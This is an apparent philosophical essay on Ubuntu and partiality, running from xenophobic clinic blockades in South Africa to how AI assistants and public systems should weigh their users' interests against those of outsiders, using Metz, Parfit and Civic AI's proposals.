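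The ubuntu tradition exists on both sides of the border between Zimbabwe and South Africa. In *Border and Poor Migrants*, Nyamudo (2023) uses the ethic of ubuntu, or *hunhu*, to discuss poor people who cross from Zimbabwe into South Africa. A migrant at a Johannesburg clinic may have grown up with the same ubuntu maxim as the man asking for her identity card.

Metz's argument from gratitude might help some foreigners too. When António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, condemned the attacks in April 2026, he recalled that international and African solidarity had sustained the struggle against apartheid. If the state should favour people who took risks for that struggle, it is hard to see why those people would have to be South African. This would do little to help a young Malawian, however, because Metz's argument is about what individuals did, and she was not yet born at the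 time.

A partial Ubuntu therefore lets the health department favour citizens somewhat, though less than it lets a mother favour her son. The tie between a state and each of its millions of citizens is weak, and if stronger ties justify more priority, this one should justify little. Citizenship might decide who gets an earlier hip appointment, but it should not decide whether a woman in labour gets a midwife. Christopher Wareham has written separately about how partiality bears on allocating scarce medical resources.

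### Equal care for whose descendants?

In 2023, Shozi and Thaldar applied Ubuntu to heritable human genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants will inherit. They argued that Ubuntu supports equal access to this technology as a health service for future generations, because a community binds together its past, present and future members.

The University of Cape Town's *Ethics Washing* (2024) accuses them of using Ubuntu to justify a liberal policy they already favoured. It says they merely assert that the community reaches across generations, and neglect debates within Ubuntu that would have challenged their conclusion. It contrasts them with Phila Msimang, who also starts from a tie between generations but asks what a good ancestor would do, which gives people a reason to be wary of technology that might harm their descendants. The commentary lists AI ethics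 among the other fields where writers now apply Ubuntu, and finds that some work in these fields uses it only to support conclusions the writers already held.

The dispute over partiality is one of the debates that could weaken Shozi and Thaldar's argument. Deriving equal access from Ubuntu requires showing that future people belong to the community and that the community owes all its members equal care. Anyone who thinks that duties weaken with distance will doubt the second claim, since people who will live in two hundred years are very distant from us.

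Immigrants also pose a problem for the first claim. If a community includes people who do not exist yet, it is hard to see how it could exclude a pregnant immigrant at the clinic door. If it does exclude her, equal access for future generations means equal access for only some people's descendants, and may not include her child. This is a more pressing problem of equality than who will have access to embryo editing in a country where volunteers have stopped pregnant women from seeing a midwife.

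### Is Ubuntu only for villages?

Some philosophers see the trouble in South African cities as confirmation that Ubuntu is outdated. In "The End of Ubuntu" (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that Ubuntu needs small, undifferentiated communities, which have mostly disappeared. They called it a "narrative of return", a promise to solve modern problems by going back to an African past, and pointed out that earlier promises of this kind, such as African socialism, had failed.

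Matolino and Kwindingwi opened with an incident in the centre of Bloemfontein, in a passage that Molefe and Muade quote. A minibus taxi driver reversed onto the pavement and knocked a man down. He got out, kicked the man in the stomach and drove off, while other men stood by. The Minister of Police later complained on television about the lack of ubuntu. Matolino and Kwindingwi asked why the minister had expected to find any in the middle of Bloemfontein.

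Molefe and Muade reply that some African societies, such as Great Zimbabwe and the Zulu and Yoruba kingdoms, were large and contained varied groups of people. This is a useful correction, but a large kingdom can still consist of villages where everyone knows everyone else. It would help more to know how people in those kingdoms treated strangers from distant parts of the same kingdom.

They also reply that kindness, tolerance and compassion do not depend on the size of a society. The minister could have appealed to the golden rule or to human rights without surprising anyone. If conditions in the cities make it hard for people to acquire ubuntu, they think the fault lies with politicians who have not provided safety, policing and decent institutions.

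In a large society, the identity part of harmony is harder to sustain than the solidarity part. Strangers in a city can still show solidarity. A bystander in Bloemfontein could have helped the man off the pavement without knowing his name, and a nurse can look after a patient she will never see again. Metz allows that a nation can be a "we" to some degree, but sixty million people will never share an identity as fully as a family does. The objection is therefore much stronger against a version of Ubuntu that requires a shared way of life than against one that mainly requires people to care about one another.

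Solidarity is the part of ubuntu that survives the move to the city, and this may be fortunate for a foreigner at a clinic. She needs treatment, and she can get it from people who do not regard her as one of them.

Matolino, in *Ubuntu and Violence* (2025), has since made the sceptical case more fully and more angrily. He says his grandparents lived by ubuntu in villages where it needed no defence. Colonial rule and apartheid broke up the communities that had sustained it, and the governments that followed have often been brutal and corrupt themselves. He borrows the Cameroonian thinker Achille Mbembe's idea that such rulers and their subjects live in an uneasy "cohabitation", in which the habits of power spread into everyday life. Matolino thinks harmony was an attractive goal for people who already got along fairly well, but that most Africans today are more concerned with survival.

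Survival and harmony do not always conflict. A pregnant migrant's survival may depend on whether the people at the gate show her solidarity. Matolino could reply that these people are also struggling to survive, and that telling hungry people to live in harmony will not find them work. He is surely right about that, but it is a reason to want jobs as well as Ubuntu and does not show that the advice to live in harmony is wrong.

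His own examples also somewhat weaken his argument. He cites South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission and Rwanda's *gacaca* courts, which dealt with the genocide, as examples of the humaneness called ubuntu. He acknowledges that both had problems, but they operated in badly broken societies, so ubuntu must have had some effect outside a peaceful village.

### What the marches are evidence of

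Crux's *Scapegoats not thieves* (2026), an article about an earlier wave of protests that year, says the unrest has raised questions about the fate of ubuntu. Those questions may be about whether South Africans live by ubuntu, or about whether it was ever a good guide to how anyone should live. The violence is much better evidence on the first question than on the second.

Sule argues in *Xenophobia and the end of ontological ubuntu* (2022) that xenophobia makes "ontological" ubuntu untenable. By "ontological" ubuntu he means the claim that Africans are communal by nature, in contrast to individualistic Westerners. But he thinks ubuntu survives as an "axiological" ideal, a standard for how people ought to behave that all human beings can aspire to.

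This seems right, and the argument does not depend on most South Africans being hostile to foreigners. If living communally were simply the African way of being, we would not expect organised groups to check papers outside clinics. President Ramaphosa said in June 2026 that "South Africans are not xenophobic", and crowds in a few cities cannot show what some sixty million people think. Other South Africans went to court to get the clinics open. But the staff who collaborated with Operation Dudula, and the slow response that Judge Wilson criticised, suggest that the problem extended beyond the marchers.

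Mthombeni (2022), in *Xenophobia in South Africa*, is sceptical about ubuntu for a different reason. In Mthombeni's view, commentators who call South Africans xenophobic and prescribe ubuntu as the cure overlook what apartheid left behind. Mthombeni argues that poor South Africans are themselves "native foreigners", pushed to the margins of their own country, and that a movement like Operation Dudula is a symptom of unsolved colonial and political problems. Joseph Kizito, the Catholic bishop quoted in Crux, similarly calls the talk of migrants stealing jobs a distraction from the real causes.

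If Mthombeni is right, preaching ubuntu to the marchers will not accomplish much, but that does not excuse the blockades. A man can be a victim of apartheid's legacy and still wrong the woman he turns away. If Metz is right that the state owes repentance to people it has treated unjustly, ubuntu also implies that the government should make amends to the man, and that he should take his complaint to the government.

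Metz replied to Matolino and Kwindingwi in "Just the Beginning for Ubuntu" (2014). Koenane and Olatunji side with Metz in *Is it the end or just the beginning of ubuntu?* (2017), but reject his charge that Matolino and Kwindingwi argued *ad hominem*. Koenane and Olatunji deny that ubuntu, as a moral theory, has to be a narrative of return. They also question whether conditions in present-day South Africa could be a reason to dismantle it. People don't conclude that promises aren't binding just because they are often broken.

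Matolino replies that ubuntu began as a way of organising society and philosophers turned it into a theory only later, so they cannot retreat to the theory whenever the practice fails. A principle drawn from one kind of life may not suit another. This is a fair challenge to anyone who recommends ubuntu on the grounds that it worked in the villages. But someone who recommends ubuntu because it explains why turning a sick woman away is wrong does not rely on that history, and can accept most of what Matolino says about the present.

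He also says that the continent's wars show ubuntu to be either largely absent or unable to influence how people behave. Only the second would mean that ubuntu does not work, and showing that would require cases where people took it seriously and behaved no better. Adeate (2022), in *The end of ubuntu*, reads Matolino's rejection more gently, as a nudge to advocate such ideals in a way that matches how they work in practice.

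*Ethics Washing* reports that Nyamnjoh and Ewuoso criticised Shozi and Thaldar for assuming that participants in a South African study naturally drew on ubuntu, as if where people live determines how they reason. Similarly, the fact that the marchers are South African does not show that ubuntu led them to march, or that it led others to take them to court.

The events would be better evidence of what Ubuntu requires if the marchers had learned their hostility from it. This is plausible, because praising shared identity and telling people that charity begins at home could make some of them colder towards everyone else. Molefe and Muade accept that calling for the end of Ubuntu would make sense if it were xenophobic, racist or tribalist. To find out whether Ubuntu makes people colder towards outsiders, researchers would have to ask marchers what they think they owe to foreigners and why, and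 compare them with people who hold the same beliefs about family and community but stayed at home.

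## What changes when a machine does the favouring

So far, only people with ties of their own have favoured a cousin, a colleague or a fellow citizen. An AI system may have no ties to anybody, but its makers and users can still make it favour one person over another. Metz (2021) argues in *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* that they sometimes should.

### A robot that saves your mother

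Metz's chapter in Okyere-Manu's volume is about how people should program self-driving cars, nursing robots, weapons and mining machines. He thinks the dominant answer is the utilitarian one, that a machine should do whatever can be expected to produce the greatest balance of good over bad for human beings in the long run, counting everyone's interests equally. Programmers like this answer partly because it looks easy to turn into numbers.

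Metz makes four objections to utilitarianism, all based on values he considers characteristically African. One appeals to dignity. Suppose a self-driving car carries two critically injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. A utilitarian car would do so to save two lives at the expense of one, but Metz thinks the pedestrian's dignity forbids it. Another objection appeals to the rights of groups. If foreign powers enslaved a small African people to mine minerals, and enough customers benefited, a weapon programmed to follow utilitarianism might fight for the enslavers. A third concerns self-sacrifice. Utilitarianism forbids a hungry mother to give her son the only food if she would benefit from it more. Metz thinks she may give it to him, and that a mother may also set a care robot to rescue her sickly child before her in a fire.

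The remaining objection is "family first". Metz wants a household robot to respect both the impartial and partial sides of African ethics. It should be hospitable to visitors, but "at least as a default" it should save one's mother before a visitor who is not close to the family. A utilitarian robot would compare the expected results and might well leave the mother behind if she were old and sick and the visitor young and healthy.

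Metz applies the same idea to a weaker tie, between a doctor and a patient she has treated for years. Suppose she programs a robot to nurse him during a hospital stay. Metz says it would be wrong for her to let the robot disregard his needs whenever another doctor's patient had "marginally greater needs".

None of this requires the robot to love the mother or owe her anything. Metz thinks it is sensible to regard such machines as "mere tools of their designers", without moral agency of their own. A self-driving car that fails to stop for pedestrians is not culpable. The blame lies with whoever let it onto the street when they knew, or should have known, how it would behave.

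The home robot's designers have presumably never met the mother, so she is as much a stranger to them as the visitor is. If the designers are the moral agents, and people owe more only to those they have a relationship with, the designers have no special duty to save her first. The doctor's case avoids this problem because the person who programs the robot also has the relationship.

The tie that matters in the home must therefore belong to the family. Metz seems to allow for this in his discussion of self-sacrifice, where he lets the person in charge of deploying a machine choose whom it should save. The designers' job is then to build a robot that lets a family act on its own ties. They can have an impartial reason to do so, since every family that buys one benefits in the same way.

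Treating the rule as a default also lets the mother override it. If a neighbour's child is staying the night, she might tell the robot to save the child first, and Metz's argument about self-sacrifice suggests that the robot should obey her. It is harder to say what the robot should do when the wife's mother and the husband's mother both live in the house.

### Whose ties count?

An AI system might act on a woman's own loyalties, have a supposed tie of its own to her, or do a public job that affects her along with everyone else. These roles justify very different treatment of her relatives.

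Suppose a woman's brother is out of work, and she asks her AI assistant to spend the evening finding vacancies for him and improving his application. The assistant does nothing for the other unemployed men in town. None of the readings of Ubuntu gives her much reason to feel guilty about this. Metz would say her history with her brother gives her an extra reason to help him. On Molefe's reading of Wiredu, custom permits it unless strict morality requires something else.

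But the assistant may not do anything for her that she may not do herself. She may not spread lies about another applicant, so she cannot authorise software to do it.

Her aim also matters. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes the aim that my children do not starve from the aim that I care for them. If someone else has a better chance of saving my child from harm, I would be wrong to insist on doing it myself. But a child should perhaps receive some other benefits from a parent.

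If a woman wants her brother to have a job, an assistant can help directly, since it makes little difference to him who found the advertisement. But if she wants to be a good sister, she cannot have the assistant send him affectionate messages every Sunday while she forgets about him. He might enjoy the messages, but she would have shown him very little solidarity and, on Molefe's account of personhood, done little for her own character. Kinship as Appiah describes it is easier to delegate, since a cousin who needs shelter can use a room that software booked.

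A lonely man might talk to a companion program every evening for six years, which is longer than many friendships last. Metz thinks long ties matter, so someone might conclude that the program has its own tie to the man and now owes him more than it owes other people.

On Metz's account, though, the length of a tie counts only within a communal relationship. If the program is a tool, it can offer neither the identity nor the solidarity that such a relationship requires. A hammer has no obligation to a carpenter, even if she has used it for thirty years and is fond of it. The program also has no kin and no personhood to develop, so the other partial readings do not justify its favouring anyone either.

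Someone who thinks a future system could really care about people will reject the comparison with a hammer. Even so, the system's tie would be to the man and not to his family, so his daughter might be a stranger to it. If the same system talked to ten million other people every evening, it would have similar ties to all of them. It would then favour its users over everyone else, so the insiders would be the company's customers and the outsiders would be everyone else. The company would also have a commercial reason to describe a subscription as a friendship.

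A system that manages a public clinic's appointments acts for the clinic, so a patient's family ties give it no reason to move her up the queue, just as an official's family ties give the town no reason to hire her cousin. Molefe and Muade would add that patients have equal dignity, and Wiredu would add that nobody at the back of the queue would welcome being passed over for that reason.

Metz's nursing robot is an awkward case here. In a public hospital, the robot would probably belong to the hospital, which is treating both patients. There may still be a good reason to assign the robot to one doctor's patient, such as that continuity prevents mistakes. But this reason concerns what works for patients generally, and a hospital that accepts it could still move the robot when another patient's need is much greater.

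The two roles can occur in the same conversation. When a woman's AI assistant asks a clinic's system for an appointment for her mother, the assistant may describe the mother's symptoms as fully and persuasively as the truth allows. The clinic's system should compare those symptoms with other patients'. Courts divide the roles similarly, since lawyers argue for their own clients and the judge should favour neither side.

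### Putting a number on loyalty

People can go through life without deciding exactly how much more a sister counts than a stranger. A programmer may not want to write down a number either, but a system that makes thousands of choices between relatives and strangers will tend to behave as if it had one.

Let *b* be what the insider would gain from the assistant's help, and let *B* be what the outsider would gain from the same help. Let *w* be the extra weight that the assistant gives to insiders. It helps the insider if

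*w* × *b* > *B*.

If *w* is 1, the assistant is impartial and helps whoever would gain more. Suppose instead that *w* is 3, the insider would gain 2 and the outsider would gain 5. The insider's weighted gain is 6, so the assistant helps her, although the outsider would have gained more than twice as much. With these gains, the assistant chooses the insider only if *w* is above 2.5.

Molefe's reading of Wiredu amounts to giving insiders' interests a weight of 1, with custom breaking ties in their favour. Metz's examples suggest a higher weight, but how much higher is unclear. In the hospital example, the other patient's needs are only marginally greater, so a weight of 1.1 might be enough. In the home example, suppose the mother has five years to live and the visitor has fifty. A robot that measured benefits in years of life would need a weight above 10 to save the mother.

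Metz could explain part of this difference by saying that a mother's tie is stronger than a patient's. He could also deny that years of life are the right measure, since each person would lose everything. Both replies are reasonable, but a programmer would still need to know how to treat an uncle, an old friend or a lodger. Metz also distinguishes moderate interests from trivial ones, so he probably would not want the same weight for every interest. For example, a mother's wish for a second blanket should get no extra weight against a visitor's asthma attack.

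The formula also contains no rule against harm. If a brother would gain 2 from a false rumour and a rival would lose 5, a weight of 3 would raise the brother's gain to 6, and the formula would favour spreading the rumour. Under Metz's ban on harming innocent people, an assistant would have to rule out the rumour before it compared any gains.

### Two villages and two assistants

The weight looks fairly harmless when only one assistant uses it. But suppose two villages each have a clinic with an assistant that manages its medicines. The upper village has spare antibiotics but few infections, and the lower village has spare insulin but few diabetics. Each assistant can keep its spare stock in reserve, which benefits its own village by 2, or send it to the other village, which benefits that village by 5. The assistants cannot communicate, and both use a weight of 3.

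The table gives the gain for the upper village and then the gain for the lower one.

| | Lower village keeps | Lower village sends |
|---|---|---|
| Upper village keeps | 2, 2 | 7, 0 |
| Upper village sends | 0, 7 | 5, 5 |

Each assistant compares 3 × 2 with 5 and keeps its stock. By the assistant's own standard, keeping the stock is better whatever the other assistant does. Each village therefore ends with 2, though both could have had 5.

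The result is bad even for someone who thinks each assistant is right to give its own village triple weight. By the upper assistant's weighting, the outcome is worth 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 if both keep their stock and 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 if both send it.

Any weight below 2.5 would have avoided the problem here, because both assistants would send their stock. But a small weight can still cause it in other cases. If keeping the stock were worth 4 instead of 2, a weight of 1.5 would be enough to make both assistants keep it, and each village would get 4 instead of 5. Smaller weights do limit the loss, because an assistant keeps its stock only if that gains its village more than *B* divided by *w*. In a symmetrical case like this one, with a weight of 3 a village can lose at most two-thirds of what it could have had, and with a weight of 1.1 at most about a tenth.

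### Parfit's argument

Parfit described problems of this kind before AI assistants existed. In one of his Parent's Dilemmas, two parents who cannot communicate can each save either his own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Each does better for his own child by saving him, whatever the other parent does. But if both do this, both children suffer the greater harm.

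Parfit gives similar arguments about people's duties to pupils, patients, clients and fellow citizens. If two lawyers each put their own client first, both clients may end up worse off. The same may happen to the citizens of two countries if each government puts its own citizens first. Parfit attributes the problem to people giving priority, whether to themselves or to others, so it can arise even if the lawyers care nothing about themselves.

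He calls common-sense morality "directly collectively self-defeating" in such cases, meaning that if everyone successfully does what it requires, everyone achieves their own moral aims less well than if nobody had done so. Each parent aimed to protect his own child, and each child is worse off, so a partialist cannot dismiss this as a utilitarian complaint about the total amount of good.

She might reply that morality is about what each person should do, and that poor results when everyone does it are simply bad luck. Parfit answers that on most views morality is a collective code, meant to settle how we should all act. A code does that poorly if the results are bad by its own standard when everyone follows it.

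This reply may help a parent, who chooses only for himself, but it is much less useful to a company that sells the same assistant to both villages, because the company is choosing a rule for both clinics at once. If it sets the weight at 3, it knows that patients in both villages will go without medicine they could have had. On Metz's view, the assistants are tools and their makers are responsible for them, so the company cannot say that each assistant was only being loyal. If two rival companies supply the villages, each controls only one side, and the problem is closer to the one the parents face.

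Parfit would revise common-sense morality only where it defeats itself. In those cases, he says, we should all ideally do what best achieves everyone's own moral aims, so both clinics should send their stock. Since some people will not cooperate, he adds that each person ought to do their part if they believe enough others will.

To see what "enough" means, suppose there are six villages. Each can spend a day working for itself, which gives it 2 units of benefit, or working on a shared flood-warning system, which gives 1 to each of the other five. If none contributes, every village gets 2, and if all contribute, every village gets 5. A village that contributes along with two others still gets only 2, but with three others it gets 3. So four contributors are enough. Under Parfit's rule, each village should join if it expects at least four contributors, including itself. When exactly four contribute,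 the two villages that stay out get 6 each, but each contributor gets 2 less than if all six had joined.

Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, considers the objection that such a rule is ad hoc, added only to fix the cases that cause trouble. He replies that common-sense morality is already a varied collection of rules, so another one does no great harm. He also agrees with Parfit that the rule corrects a real mistake, which is to look only at what each person does and ignore what people do together. He acknowledges that the philosopher Frank Jackson disputes this.

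Several critics, including Arthur Kuflik and Kieran Setiya, have argued that common-sense morality already has rules or assumptions that prevent it from defeating itself. Hammerton notes that Parfit made them a significant concession in 1986. If they are right, partiality as people ordinarily practise it is less vulnerable than Parfit thought. But a programmer who copied the priority for insiders without the other rules would still produce the villages' problem.

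### Love, promises and repeated dealings

Parfit allows one exception. Imagine that two strangers each have four children, all in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. Parents who love their children may be unable to let one of their own die, so they save two children in all when they could have saved six. Parfit thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children in this way, even though more children die in such cases.

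On Metz's account, machines don't love, so an assistant could follow Parfit's rule without weakening the kind of love a good parent needs. The family's love still matters, because few parents would want a household robot that might leave their son in a fire to rescue three strangers. This worry hardly applies to the spare antibiotics. Parfit says that governments, at least, ought to be able to stop giving priority to their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens, and the clinics seem closer to governments than to parents.

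An agreement would be better still. Parfit argues that if the two parents could communicate, then under common-sense morality itself they should make a joint conditional promise that neither will put his own child first, provided the other promises the same. Each parent would make this promise for his own child's sake. The clinics' assistants could do the same, since exchanging messages between the clinics should be easy.

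It is hard to make sure that both sides keep the promise, since a clinic that receives insulin and keeps its antibiotics gets 7. They could exchange the medicines at the same time, or let each side inspect the other's stock records. Repeated dealings also help. If both clinics send their stock every week for ten weeks, each gains 50. If one cheats in the first week and neither sends anything afterwards, the cheat gains 7 that week and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 25.

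Ubuntu gives the villages another reason to make the agreement. Two villages that arrange to exchange medicine every week have begun to form what Metz would call a "we". Wiredu would ask the upper village to imagine needing the antibiotics itself, which would give it a reason to send them even if the lower village had no insulin to offer.

### People without an assistant

A woman who puts her mother first usually does other people little harm, partly because her energy, memory and time are limited. An AI assistant removes most of these limits. Suppose a clinic has twenty cancelled appointments a week, which used to go to whoever rang. Now five hundred households have assistants that check the booking page every few seconds, and they take all twenty for people who would each gain 2 units of benefit from an earlier check-up. A widow without a phone, and nineteen people like her, would each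 have gained 5. The town therefore gains 60 units less each week than if those twenty people had been seen, even though no assistant has lied or jumped a queue.

The assistants probably did not compare the widow's gain with their users' gains. She is in nobody's contacts and has sent no request, so they have no record of her. In effect, her interests get a weight of zero, although nobody decided that she did not count. A developer could believe that every person matters and still build an assistant that treats her as if she did not.

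When AI assistants favour their own users, people without an assistant can be left with less. People often defend partiality by pointing out that strangers have families too, so if everyone looks after their own, everybody has somebody. This defence is reasonable when everybody does have somebody. But suppose there are three people and two assistants, each with a different user. Each assistant gives its own user a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1. Each user gets a total of 4, with 3 from their own assistant and 1 from the other, while the person without an assistant gets a total of 2.

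Unequal access can also add to existing inequalities. Douglas, writing about partiality towards one's own future children, observes that children whose well-off parents favour them with money are likely to end up richer than others. An expensive assistant that finds better schools, earlier appointments and cheaper loans could have a similar effect for a user's whole family.

Parfit's argument does not help the widow much. It shows why people who could all gain from cooperating should cooperate, and she has nothing that the five hundred households want. Parfit himself admits that his argument does not establish a wholly impartial version of common-sense morality, in which everyone tries to achieve everyone's moral aims, because this would not make things better for everyone. He calls people whose own aims would do better without it "outsiders", and compares them to the rich and powerful, who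 have bodyguards and could rationally accept a world where nobody helps strangers in distress. Households with good assistants are in a rather similar position.

The universal readings of Ubuntu therefore help her more than a bargain does, because Wiredu's exchange of places and Metz's account of dignity apply whether or not she has anything to trade. Both give the households a reason to accept a fairer booking system without requiring them to stop looking after their own.

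Giving everyone an assistant would help only partly. The widow would have a chance at an appointment, but there would still be only twenty, and the fastest assistants would get them. Equal access would not have saved the two villages, since both already had assistants. It would help more if the clinic's own system, which does a public job, held cancelled appointments for a few hours and gave them out by need. It could also keep some for people who come in person.

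### What Civic AI says about other communities

Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, research director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have proposed a way to build AI for particular communities. Their proposal, Civic AI, draws on Joan Tronto's ethics of care and on Shinto, not on Ubuntu. Each system would be a *kami*, which in Shinto is the guardian spirit of a place such as a river or a grove. Civic AI's home page describes each one as a "bounded local steward" that communities govern, inspect and can shut down, and lists neighbourhoods, schools, unions, faith groups, cities and diasporas among its possible users.

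*⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, the Civic AI manifesto that Tang presented at DeepMind, recommends a "hyper-local, parochial moral scope". Tang and Green mostly mean that a system should have a limited job, though the phrase could be read as a call for parochial AI. For example, a system that guards a river would not try to run the forest. They hope that many small systems will prevent a single powerful one from running everything.

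Limiting a system's job does not settle whose interests it should consider while doing it. A river steward could open a sluice to protect its own bank and flood the village downstream without exceeding its mandate. Civic AI's answers to common objections recast parochialism as "boundedness" but concede that boundedness can become insularity.

Tang and Green recognise the danger that the two clinics illustrate. They write in their manifesto that even a system that serves its principal perfectly can contribute to wider conflict, because its actions affect other people. They call the problem of getting systems and their users to cooperate "horizontal alignment", and they added the last of their six principles, symbiosis, to deal with it. They explain that Tronto's account describes how people practise care within a community, but does not cover what would stop many caring systems from competing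 until one dominates.

In Civic AI's current account of symbiosis, systems that serve different communities should sign treaties as peers, with no central system in charge. The treaties cover how systems exchange information, what safety rules they share, and where people can appeal when a problem crosses a boundary. No system may widen its scope without fresh authority and local consent. A local system should deal with problems itself and pass them up only when it cannot handle a harm to people's lives, safety or livelihoods.

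The example is a flood-relief system called the River-Steward, whose licence lasts six weeks. It signs a regional aid treaty that covers shared formats, safety alerts and appeals. When a housing problem crosses a boundary, it passes the problem to a regional steward and logs the reason and the duration. At the end of the six weeks it gives its maps and institutional records to the housing office and shuts down.

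The right of appeal could help outsiders. Civic AI also holds that people have standing because decisions affect their lives, and that would seem to include the family downstream whose house the sluice flooded. Tang and Green say that their treaties should respect justice, equality and freedom. They also say that people without votes, such as immigrants and teenagers, have taken part in Taiwan's digital deliberations. In a conversation published by archive.tw (2026), Tang says the aim is to train systems that are good at "bridging across communities".

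The proposal is much less specific about how to divide things that two communities both need. If people from two towns want the River-Steward's forty dry beds, a shared data format does not determine who should get them. The two clinics might not trigger any of the safeguards. If each can just about cope with its own reserve, neither has a harm it cannot handle, so neither passes anything up, and both villages keep getting 2 instead of 5. In its summary, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* is even vaguer, and says mainly that systems with different perspectives must coexist, cooperate and adapt.

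The villages could sensibly fix this with a treaty under which each clinic sends its spare medicine whenever the other would gain more than twice as much from it. They would also have to decide what to do about a seasonal worker who sleeps in a barn between the two villages and is registered at neither clinic. Tang and Green leave open who should draw the boundaries of "local", and until somebody does, neither assistant has a reason to treat him as local.

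## How Ubuntu-based AI proposals and tested models treat outsiders

Tang and Green leave open who counts as local to a community's AI system. Writers who base AI ethics on Ubuntu also need to say who "the community" is, since nearly all of them want AI to serve it. They may mean a system's users, everyone it affects, a country, Africa or all of humanity, and some mean several of these at once.

Suppose a South African province buys a chatbot that books clinic appointments in Zulu and Sotho. Local people helped design it and like it. A farm worker from Malawi with diabetes needs an appointment, but the chatbot asks for a South African identity number, which she doesn't have. Nobody meant to exclude her. A proposal that accounts for outsiders should give the province a reason to change the chatbot and help it decide what to do if the change makes citizens wait longer.

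### Everyone the system affects

Sabelo Mhlambi, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, set off much of this discussion with his 2020 paper "From Rationality to Relationality". He argues that AI developers adopted the Western idea that rationality makes someone a person. In a passage reproduced by The Living Library, he says this idea has always excluded people, because racism and sexism kept many from counting as full persons.

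Mhlambi would instead look at how people relate to others. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that, on this view, people become complete persons by serving their community and can lose and regain that standing. The standards are social progress, social harmony and human dignity, and someone who damages any of them is "not a person". Wright suggests that a machine could fail in the same way.

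Taken alone, this counts against the farm worker, who may have picked the province's fruit for years without anyone regarding it as service to the community. But dignity is one of the three standards. Wright's example of violating those standards is algorithmic bias that marginalises certain communities, so the chatbot's builders would seem to be more at fault than the farm worker.

Mhlambi is more explicit in an interview, the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A*, where he says builders should focus on "the dignity of all people affected" by a system. This includes the farm worker if a system can affect people by ignoring them. If the clinic still takes walk-in patients, a developer might say the chatbot hasn't changed her situation, but if the clinic closed its telephone line when it introduced the chatbot, she is clearly worse off. In both cases, a developer who looks only at the people in the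 chatbot's records would miss her.

A summary of the interview in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) adds that AI systems should get their purpose from a community's values and beliefs, and that companies should see themselves as part of the communities they build for. This could make a company easier to hold to account. But if most people in the province believe that foreigners belong at the back of the queue, their beliefs conflict with the dignity of everyone affected. Mhlambi would presumably put dignity first, since he also wants to eliminate imbalances of power, but neither summary contains a rule for resolving such a conflict.

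One of the proverbs he uses may offer slight support for a duty to whoever needs help. Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* (2022) quotes it as "He passed by a hut being built and did not tie a knot." The proverb implies that the man was wrong, without specifying whose hut it was. In a village, though, the builder would usually be a neighbour, and the man at least saw the hut.

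*Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), which Mhlambi wrote with Tiribelli, has a wider scope than his earlier work. It is about harms to autonomy that fall hardest on the most vulnerable "on a global scale", who clearly include a Malawian farm worker. Mhlambi and Tiribelli propose rethinking autonomy as something people have through their relationships, but this still does not determine how many appointments the worker should get when there are too few.

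### Africa as the outsider

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion discourse*, also begin with exclusion, in this case of Africans. Congolese cobalt goes into computer chips and African data goes into training algorithms, but Africans have had little say in how either is used. They recommend Ubuntu as a guide to putting existing principles such as justice and solidarity into practice, so that the benefits of AI reach Africa too.

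Their definition of the community broadens as the argument goes on. At one point they describe an individual who must submit to their community to qualify as a person. Elsewhere the community is Sub-Saharan Africa, whose countries they think share a history and broadly communitarian values. By the end it is "common humanity", and they expect Ubuntu to create solidarity through communal relations across the globe. They also say that Ubuntu resembles the golden rule, a view close to Wiredu's.

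The difference between these readings matters in one of Gwagwa and colleagues' own examples, Kenya, where propagandists have used data and AI to inflame ethnic tensions around elections. Telling each side to value its community would not ease those tensions, because each side already does. Only the widest reading gives a Kikuyu voter a reason to care what happens to a Luo voter. Yet Gwagwa and colleagues blame a "neoliberal divisive agenda" for the objection that Africa is too varied to have a single set of values. That seems too quick, because a small ethnic group might have good reasons of its own to ask whose values will count as African.

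Gwagwa and colleagues do give an example of people welcoming outsiders. Nehanda Charwe Nyakasikana, a spirit medium in what is now Zimbabwe, promoted good relations between the Zezuru people and European settlers. But the relations did not last, and the colonial authorities hanged her in 1898 after an uprising against the settlers. Gwagwa and colleagues do not discuss what a community still owes to guests who, like these settlers, take its land.

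Gwagwa and colleagues' most useful idea for the farm worker is a distinction between three groups whom data tends to fail. The "uncounted" are in no database. The "unaccounted" are only partly represented, perhaps because they are too poor to be online much. The "discounted" are in the databases, but governments and companies ignore them because they have so little money. To the chatbot, the farm worker is uncounted, and Gwagwa and colleagues would surely want the province to do something about it.

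The proposals don't cover what to do when including one group means leaving out another. If the province has money to add only one more language, an appeal to inclusion supports both Chichewa, which would help a few thousand Malawians, and Venda, which would help a larger number of citizens who also struggle with Zulu.

### Members, users and institutions

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, Van Norren (2022) reviews a report by UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology that preceded UNESCO's AI guidelines. In her view, Ubuntu favours sharing over competition and consensus decision-making over representative democracy. On privacy, she takes Ubuntu to mean that people should be open with members of their group and that the group as a whole should have stronger protection.

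This rule treats members and outsiders differently, so its effects on outsiders are easier to work out. Suppose a village keeps its health records in a shared system that is open to every resident but closed to outsiders. If cholera breaks out, the residents learn of it at once. Group privacy then protects them but endangers the village downstream, which drinks from the same river and does not get the news.

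According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Van Norren cites a proverb that says people who must choose between wealth and preserving another's life should choose the life. By this proverb, the upper village could refuse to give its records to a company that wants to sell water filters, but it should warn the people downstream. The proverb does not cover cases where less is at stake, such as a neighbouring clinic's request for the same records to plan its staffing.

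*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) focuses instead on users. It recommends Ubuntu as an ethical anchor for language models, so that the experiences of "all users" inform their design, especially users from marginalised communities. This covers a wide range of users, but the farm worker is not one, because the chatbot turned her away at the first question, so a developer could consult every user without learning about her.

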